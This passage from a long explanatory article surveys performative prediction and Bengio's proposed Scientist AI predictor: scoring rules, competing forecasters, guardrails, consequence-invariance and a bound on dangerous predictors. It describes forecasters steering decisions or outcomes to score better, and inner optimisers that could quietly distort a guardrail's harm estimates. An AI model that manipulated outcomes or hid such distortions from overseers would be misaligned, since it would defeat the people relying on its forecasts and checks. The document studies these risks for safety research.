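People could instead keep an ordinary forecaster and change how they score it. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that the usual scores can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructs a simple class of scores that avoids this in a model with audits. Oesterheld and colleagues find that for two outcomes, a suitable score can make the best forecast as close to honest as we like, if we know a limit on how strongly the world reacts. But the stakes then have to vary enormously, which they compare to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no score can remove the error entirely.

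In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) score only the gap between the forecast and the probability it led to. For the coin, this means dropping the $p(1-p)$ part of the Brier score. A forecast of 0.7 then has a penalty of 0 and 0.8 has one of about 0.006, so exaggerating no longer lowers the penalty. For the bank, 0.3 and 0.95 both have a penalty of 0, so the predictor no longer has an incentive to cause a run, but it has no incentive to avoid one either.

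Using this score requires estimating the event's true probability once the forecast has been made, which takes repeated outcomes under the same conditions, for example from a hundred similar banks. For a single event, such as a war, we can't tell from the outcome alone how much of the penalty came from a bad forecast and how much from the event's unpredictability.

Another approach is to ask for conditional forecasts, one for each way people might respond. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast for an epidemic is high, and distancing prevents the outbreak. Any unconditional forecast may then make itself wrong, but the pair "many cases without distancing, few cases with it" can be correct whatever officials do. This works if the forecast affects the number of cases only through the officials' decision.

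Conditional forecasts give a forecaster a new way to cheat. Suppose a doctor will use whichever of two treatments has the better forecast. Treatment A works half the time and treatment B a quarter of the time. If the forecaster is honest, the doctor chooses A, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that A works only 20% of the time, the doctor chooses B, whose results are easier to predict, and the expected score improves to 0.19. The false forecast is never tested because nobody tries A. Boeken and colleagues adapt the example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that no scoring rule for a single forecaster can solve the problem if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best.

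### Forecasters that compete

Hudson avoids Othman and Sandholm's result by using two or more forecasters. Each forecaster's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always add up to zero. The decision-maker judges each option by its most favourable forecast and chooses the best option.

Suppose both forecasters claim that treatment A works 20% of the time. The doctor chooses B, both are right about B, and both receive zero. If one of them instead tells the truth about A, the doctor chooses A, and the honest forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25, which is 0.09 better than the other's 0.34. Misleading the doctor therefore isn't an equilibrium, because one forecaster can always gain by exposing it. Steering the doctor towards a predictable treatment gains nothing either, since it improves both scores equally and the improvement cancels out. Context swapping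 similarly gave the benefit of an easier environment to a competitor.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this set-up, the decision-maker takes the best option and all forecasters are honest about it. Among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. Hudson concludes that this kind of honesty is very unlikely to arise by accident, and that developers would have to build it in.

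The method also worked in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which Hudson deliberately rewarded networks during training for influencing the decision. Without competition, a network's forecasts for the chosen actions became very accurate, but its accuracy over all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. The decision-maker's results also stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy kept rising. Competition between two different forecasts from the same network also removed manipulation the network had already learned, and it worked faster than just taking away the reward for manipulation.

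One drawback is that forecasts for the options nobody chooses may remain somewhat inaccurate, unless the decision-maker sometimes picks at random among several acceptable options. The options also have to be described in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants without saying what to order at each. A forecaster could predict that the professor won't enjoy the meal, and so influence the professor to order something cheap. Hudson's proofs also assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. The simulation relaxed this assumption by randomly switching off parts of the network to make the forecasts disagree, and competition still worked, but nobody has yet shown the same for forecasters with different information about real events.

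## A proposal to train a predictor that has no stake in outcomes

Hudson's forecasters are scored on events that happen after people have read the forecasts. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose instead to train a predictor only on a fixed set of records and never to reward it for anything its published answers bring about. They call the design Scientist AI, and in June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it.

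*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* described the design in 2025 without equations. A world model generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. People could use the system to do research, to check actions that AI agents propose, and to help design more capable AI safely. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) added a formal argument for one component, the predictor.

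### The target

The predictor takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the answer is 0.05. A query can also include a context $x$, which the predictor takes as given when it judges the statement $y$. The number it should return is

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,\,D_n)$$

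where $D_n$ is a fixed dataset of $n$ records and $P_0$ is the prior, the probabilities before any data. $P_n$ is called the Bayesian posterior. The prior covers causal models, which are programs that state how each fact depends on others, and it favours short ones. The target is therefore a close relative of Solomonoff prediction, with statements in place of bits.

Nobody can compute this posterior exactly, so a neural network $Q$ has to approximate it. Training lowers a loss $J$ that is zero only when $Q$ agrees with $P_n$ on every query. According to the 2025 paper, more computing power should make the system both more accurate and safer because there is only one such optimum. Bengio and colleagues call the target honest because its answers depend only on the prior and the data, not on what the answers would cause. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor.

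### Relabelling text as claims

A language model trained on a swindler's emails learns to continue them as a swindler would. Bengio and colleagues instead want their predictor to work out whether the swindler's claims are true. They would therefore label direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems in the training data as facts, and rewrite everything else as a record that someone said something, with the source, place and date. For example, the dataset would state that the Flat Earth Society's website said in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward.

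Whether the claim is true then becomes a hidden variable that helps explain why someone made it. A second network, the Explainer, proposes statements that could account for a record. Whenever the record contains a claim, one of the proposed statements must be that the claim is true.

The difference matters when people have reasons to mislead. Suppose half of all banks are sound, and that sound banks say they are sound 95% of the time and weak banks say so 90% of the time. A system that imitates banks will give a 92.5% probability that a bank will call itself sound. Once a bank has done so, a predictor that treats the statement as a claim will give only a 51% probability that the bank is sound.

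This is the least finished part of the design. The paper lists what the relabelling must achieve but gives no algorithm. It is also unclear what would make the network read "the bank is sound" as a statement about the bank. If all the data in a field are claims, the network might instead learn what well-informed people would say. Bengio and colleagues argue that facts give shorter explanations, since one fact can account for what thousands of people say in many languages. This argument is convincing for the shape of the Earth, but less so for a mistake that everyone shares. They treat the idea as an assumption and suggest testing it, for instance by asking the same question about the fact and about the claim, in several paraphrases and translations.

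Relabelling also doesn't remove what the network has learned about human aims. Bengio and colleagues argue that one could still get ordinary next-word predictions by asking the predictor what a given person would write. So it can model a swindler as well as a language model can, without having to give the swindler's answer to a question about the facts.

### What training may not reward

The central rule is that the loss, the way training updates the network, and the choice among its saved versions must not depend on the consequences of deploying the predictor's answers, whether those consequences are actual, predicted or desired. Of the four ways to train on the bank, the rule permits only fitting a fixed set of records. It forbids rewarding published forecasts and keeping the copies that score best after publication.

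The predictor may still learn to answer questions about consequences, such as "If the system announces 0.95, will there be a run?" It must treat the announcement as an intervention, set from outside, so that the announcement can change the probabilities it assigns to future events but not to past ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest splitting the loss into a part for explaining the records and a part for predicting the future, and preventing the second part from changing how the predictor explains the records.

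Outcomes observed after deployment may enter a larger dataset for a later training run. If each record includes the forecast that people read, the next predictor can learn how customers react to forecasts in general, instead of just moving towards the latest outcome. But the rule applies only within a single training run, so selection between runs could still favour predictors that influence outcomes. Copying the best learners had this effect in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

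### Separate code that weighs consequences

Ordinary program code, called the scaffold, determines what to publish. It searches for a fixed point, and the bank example has two, 0.3 and 0.95. The scaffold must choose between them by a written rule that people can audit. If the rule is to take the one with the lower predicted chance of harm, it would publish 0.3. Bengio and colleagues supply the ranking rule that was missing from Muehlhauser's derivation, but they put it in the scaffold rather than the network.

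The scaffold also contains a guardrail. For a harmful event $H$ that the designers have chosen, the guardrail asks the predictor how much publishing an answer $q$ would raise the log-odds of $H$, compared with publishing nothing:

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{Q(H\mid \text{publish } q)}{1-Q(H\mid \text{publish } q)}-\ln\frac{Q(H\mid \text{publish nothing})}{1-Q(H\mid \text{publish nothing})}$$

A negative result counts as zero. If $\Delta$ reaches a set threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer. Let $H$ be a run on the bank, which has a probability of 0.2 if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing 0.3 raises the probability to 0.3 and gives a $\Delta$ of about 0.54. Publishing 0.95 gives a $\Delta$ of about 4.3. With a threshold of 1, the scaffold would release the first forecast and withhold the second.

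In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that telling the user would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction.

The scaffold selects outputs for their consequences, so the complete system does have an aim. Bengio and colleagues accept this but point out that people can read the scaffold's selection rule. But the rule acts on numbers from the network, so if the network underestimates harm, the guardrail will let harmful answers through, however clear the code is. The method also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which it may not be if silence alarms the bank's customers.

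### Swapping futures that are equally likely

LawZero illustrates the remaining worry with a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict the result of Brazil's next match. The player could make the prediction come true by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. *Consequence-invariance* is an attempt to state mathematically that a predictor has no preference among outcomes.

Think of every possible history of the world, past and future together. A shuffle $\sigma$ rearranges these histories. It is allowed if it leaves the past of every history as it was and if every event has the same prior probability after the shuffle as before. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every allowed shuffle and every query,

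$$Q(y\mid x)=Q(\sigma y\mid\sigma x)$$

where $\sigma y$ is the event that $y$ turns into.

Suppose someone will toss a fair coin tomorrow, and nothing connects the coin with the bank. Swapping heads and tails is an allowed shuffle. A consequence-invariant predictor must therefore assign heads and tails the same probability, and must assign a bank run the same probability after heads as after tails. If rain has a probability of 5%, no allowed shuffle simply swaps rain with dry weather, because the two are not equally likely.

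The exact posterior always has this property. Write $\wedge$ for "and". Then

$$P_n(\sigma y\mid\sigma x)=\frac{P_0(\sigma y\wedge\sigma x\wedge D_n)}{P_0(\sigma x\wedge D_n)}=\frac{P_0(y\wedge x\wedge D_n)}{P_0(x\wedge D_n)}=P_n(y\mid x)$$

The first step is the definition of conditional probability. In the second step, the shuffle leaves $D_n$ unchanged because the data belong to the past. The numerator of the first fraction is therefore the prior probability of the shuffled version of $y\wedge x\wedge D_n$, and an allowed shuffle does not change prior probabilities. The same holds for the denominator.

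The proof is short because it assumes very little about the prior. It also works for a prior that gives most of its weight to simulated agents. If those agents want to change a certain bit, the prior already makes their preferred value more likely, so no allowed shuffle exchanges the two values, and the posterior passes. Bengio and colleagues reply that if the posterior contained a malicious agent, it would predict the harm the agent does, and the guardrail would become more cautious. That reply is good for an agent whose harmful acts the posterior predicts, but the simulated agents in the malign-prior argument could make the predicted chance of harm too low in exactly the cases that matter. The safety argument deals with this case by assuming that the prior and the data are neutral.

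Consequence invariance does not guarantee accuracy, since a predictor that answers 1/2 to every question also has it. A half-trained network will usually lack it, because its errors are asymmetric. Bengio and colleagues therefore require consequence invariance only of the training process. If training turns $Q$ into $Q'$ with some probability, it must turn $\sigma Q$ into $\sigma Q'$ with the same probability.

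Ordinary training probably violates this condition, because networks learn simple patterns sooner than complicated ones, and a shuffle can turn "it will rain on Tuesday" into an event that takes pages to describe. The paper calls the condition a strong requirement that is difficult to test from behaviour, and says a weaker version may have to replace it. It also argues informally that any loss that rewards particular outcomes would violate the condition. It is still unclear how closely the condition matches the plain ban on rewarding consequences.

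### A random walk that follows the forecast

Bengio and colleagues work through a small case in which the predictor has real influence. A marker stands on a line of whole numbers and moves one place left or right at each step. The predictor announces the probability of a step to the right, and the marker then steps right with exactly that probability, as long as it lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in this range comes true. (The formula in the paper has its inequality the wrong way round, which would make the probability of a step right one minus the forecast, but the symmetry is the same.)

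The line has a mirror symmetry. Exchanging left and right, and every forecast $q$ with $1-q$, leaves all prior probabilities unchanged, provided the prior treats all forecasts as equally likely. A consequence-invariant predictor at position $z$ must therefore give a step right the same probability that it gives a step left at $-z$. Let $b(z)$ be the forecast minus 1/2, which measures how strongly the predictor pushes the marker to the right. The condition becomes

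$$b(-z)=-b(z)$$

At zero this forces $b(0)=0$. The table shows the announced probability of a step right under three rules, each of which steers the marker as strongly as it can:

| Rule | at −4 | at −1 | at 0 | at 1 | at 4 | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer towards 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | no |
| Steer towards 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | yes |
| Steer towards the nearer of −3 and 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | yes |

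All the forecasts in the table are accurate, so no test of accuracy could distinguish these rules from a harmless one. Consequence-invariance excludes steering towards 3 because it requires the pushes at 1 and −1 to be opposite, and they are not. It permits steering towards zero, which is its own mirror image, and steering equally towards a target and its mirror image.

The second rule is also close to what a prediction-seeking agent would do. Its expected log loss is 0.81 bits everywhere except at zero, where it is 1 bit. So consequence-invariance alone does not rule out a preference for predictable futures, and the ban on rewarding published forecasts has to rule that out.

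More symmetry gives more protection. In a second example, the positions form a ring, like the hours on a clock, and a random rotation after deployment makes every position equally likely to be the starting point. Zero is then no longer special, and a consequence-invariant predictor cannot steer towards any particular position. But few real situations are this symmetric. For example, no symmetry swaps a bank run with a quiet week. Bengio and colleagues say that the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries people can describe in the predictor's language, but they do not analyse how many there are.

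### The bound on dangerous predictors

Perfect training would produce the exact posterior, but the safety theorem is about the imperfect predictors that training passes through first. A predictor counts as dangerous if, under the exact posterior, deploying it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a limit the designers have set. A predictor that causes some hazard therefore does not count as dangerous if the data give no hint of that hazard.

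Now sort all predictors into narrow bands by their loss. Two numbers describe the bands:

- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's parameters are still random.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band.

The theorem states that at every step of training

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

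The proof bounds the share of dangerous predictors in each band and then averages over the bands. Within each band, the share after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}}$ times the share before, which is at most $R_{\text{shell}}$. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest value, so the overall probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$. For example, if at most one random predictor in a million is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies the share by at most 100, the probability is at most 1 in 10,000.

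The inequality holds but may be too loose to be useful. Suppose training raises the share of dangerous predictors in some band from one in a million to one half. Then $C_{\text{bad}}$ is at least 500,000, and the theorem's upper bound on the probability is at least one half. The bound is useful only if the two factors are small, and nobody can compute either of them in practice.

Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In their example, the predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. Gradual manipulation might require 100 wrongly approved replies per user. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20{,}000}$. They argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is modest because nothing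 in training favours the dangerous predictors.

### Whether rarity is good evidence

Arguments that count possible networks can go wrong because neither random initialisation nor training makes every possible behaviour equally likely. For example, networks trained to answer yes-or-no questions often answer ten new ones correctly. Only one of the 1,024 possible sets of answers is completely right, so a simple count would suggest that a mistake is almost certain. People have raised this objection to counting against arguments that training will probably produce a scheming AI because so many possible goals fit the training data. It applies equally to an argument that training will probably not produce a dangerous predictor.

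The formal argument allows for the objection. $R_{\text{shell}}$ measures the share among networks that random initialisation would produce, not among all conceivable ones. An appendix adds a term for how much more often initialisation produces dangerous predictors than a neutral count would suggest, and another for how well the features that training can detect, such as gradients, would identify them. Including these terms does not show that they are small.

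Correlation between errors is the hardest problem. A network computes its 10,000 answers with shared features, not independently, so one false lesson, such as "gradual flattery does no harm", could produce all 10,000 errors at once. If 1% of networks learned that lesson, the share of networks making all 10,000 errors would be about 1% instead of $10^{-20{,}000}$. Bengio and colleagues present their figure only as an illustration and say that the theorem does not assume independence.

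A formula in the appendix shows how much this matters. It treats a predictor's errors as an arrow pointing in a random direction in $d$ dimensions, $m$ of which are relevant to the harm. On average, a share $m/d$ of the arrow's squared length lies in those $m$ dimensions. If the average share is 1% and a predictor counts as dangerous when its share reaches 10%, the chance that a predictor is dangerous is at most about $10^{-31{,}000}$ with a million dimensions, and at most about 1 in 1,400 with 100 dimensions. The number of possible questions is astronomically large, but a real network may go wrong in far fewer independent ways. According to the paper, dangerous predictors can also stop being rare if harmful errors line up with changes that barely affect the loss.

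Some harmful errors would barely affect the training loss. The design sets a minimum total weight for safety questions, but each question may still get very little. Suppose ten billion safety questions share 1% of the weight equally. If a dangerous predictor is wrong on 10,000 of them, with an extra loss of 2 bits each time, its average loss rises by 0.00000002 bits, which would hardly affect training.

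Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, but training finds them because it adjusts the network to reduce the loss. So the rarity of dangerous predictors gives little protection unless training has no tendency to find them. The ban on rewarding consequences removes one obvious cause of such a tendency, but the predictor could still learn false lessons that lower the loss on most questions and happen to hide a particular kind of harm.

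Bengio and colleagues propose training many predictors and searching narrow loss bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, though finding none would not confirm it. For readers who doubt the claims about training, they offer a simpler result that does not depend on counting predictors. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the exact posterior, and the deployed system becomes as safe as one that uses that posterior. The result does not establish how much computing power is enough.

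| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | proved |
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most $C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$ | proved, if some finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists |
| The network's answers approach the posterior on the questions people ask | assumed |
| Facts, more than habits of speech, will explain the relabelled text | assumed, with informal reasons |
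| The exact posterior is itself safe behind its guardrail | assumed, to be checked for each use |
| $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$ are small | argued |

The assumption about the exact posterior needs checking because small risks can add up. If 1,000 published answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 and the effects add, the log-odds rise by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Even though each answer easily passed the guardrail, a one-in-a-million risk would become about 2%.

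### Hidden beliefs and agents built on top

The Explainer expresses the predictor's reasoning as readable statements whose probabilities must be consistent with one another. This should make it harder for what the network relies on to stay hidden. But some of the network's beliefs may never appear in these statements. Bengio and colleagues accept that an inner optimiser could produce coherent explanations and still distort the answers that the guardrail depends on. They reply that such distortions would have to be coordinated, and that coordinated distortions are rare. Their reply therefore relies on the same unproved claim as the bound.

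The safety argument also leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and groups of predictors that interact. Most importantly, it leaves out systems that combine the predictor with an agent. The scaffold may let an untrusted AI agent propose actions and use the predictor to check them. The combination is an agent even if the predictor is not, and the theorem does not cover it. LawZero intends this to be the predictor's first use, and is currently researching agentic extensions, according to its paper *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The paper describes the safety argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

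### What LawZero had built by late 2026

LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers. By July 2026 it had about 40 staff, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, and it had not decided what its eventual product would be. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing power to train and evaluate the core components of Scientist AI.

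Much more money followed in September, when Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). The plans include an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada (*Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, 2026).

In late November, LawZero's research page listed papers but no trained Scientist AI. One paper reports an experiment in which existing language models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. That result is relevant to whether a model can detect that it is in training, but it does not test the safety argument. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic account from November, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

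A guardrail built quickly may differ from the predictor in the formal argument. The paper specifies a network trained from scratch rather than from an existing language model, because such a model has already learned to imitate people. It suggests retraining an existing model on relabelled text only as an experiment, to see whether the result is safer and reasons more accurately than the original.
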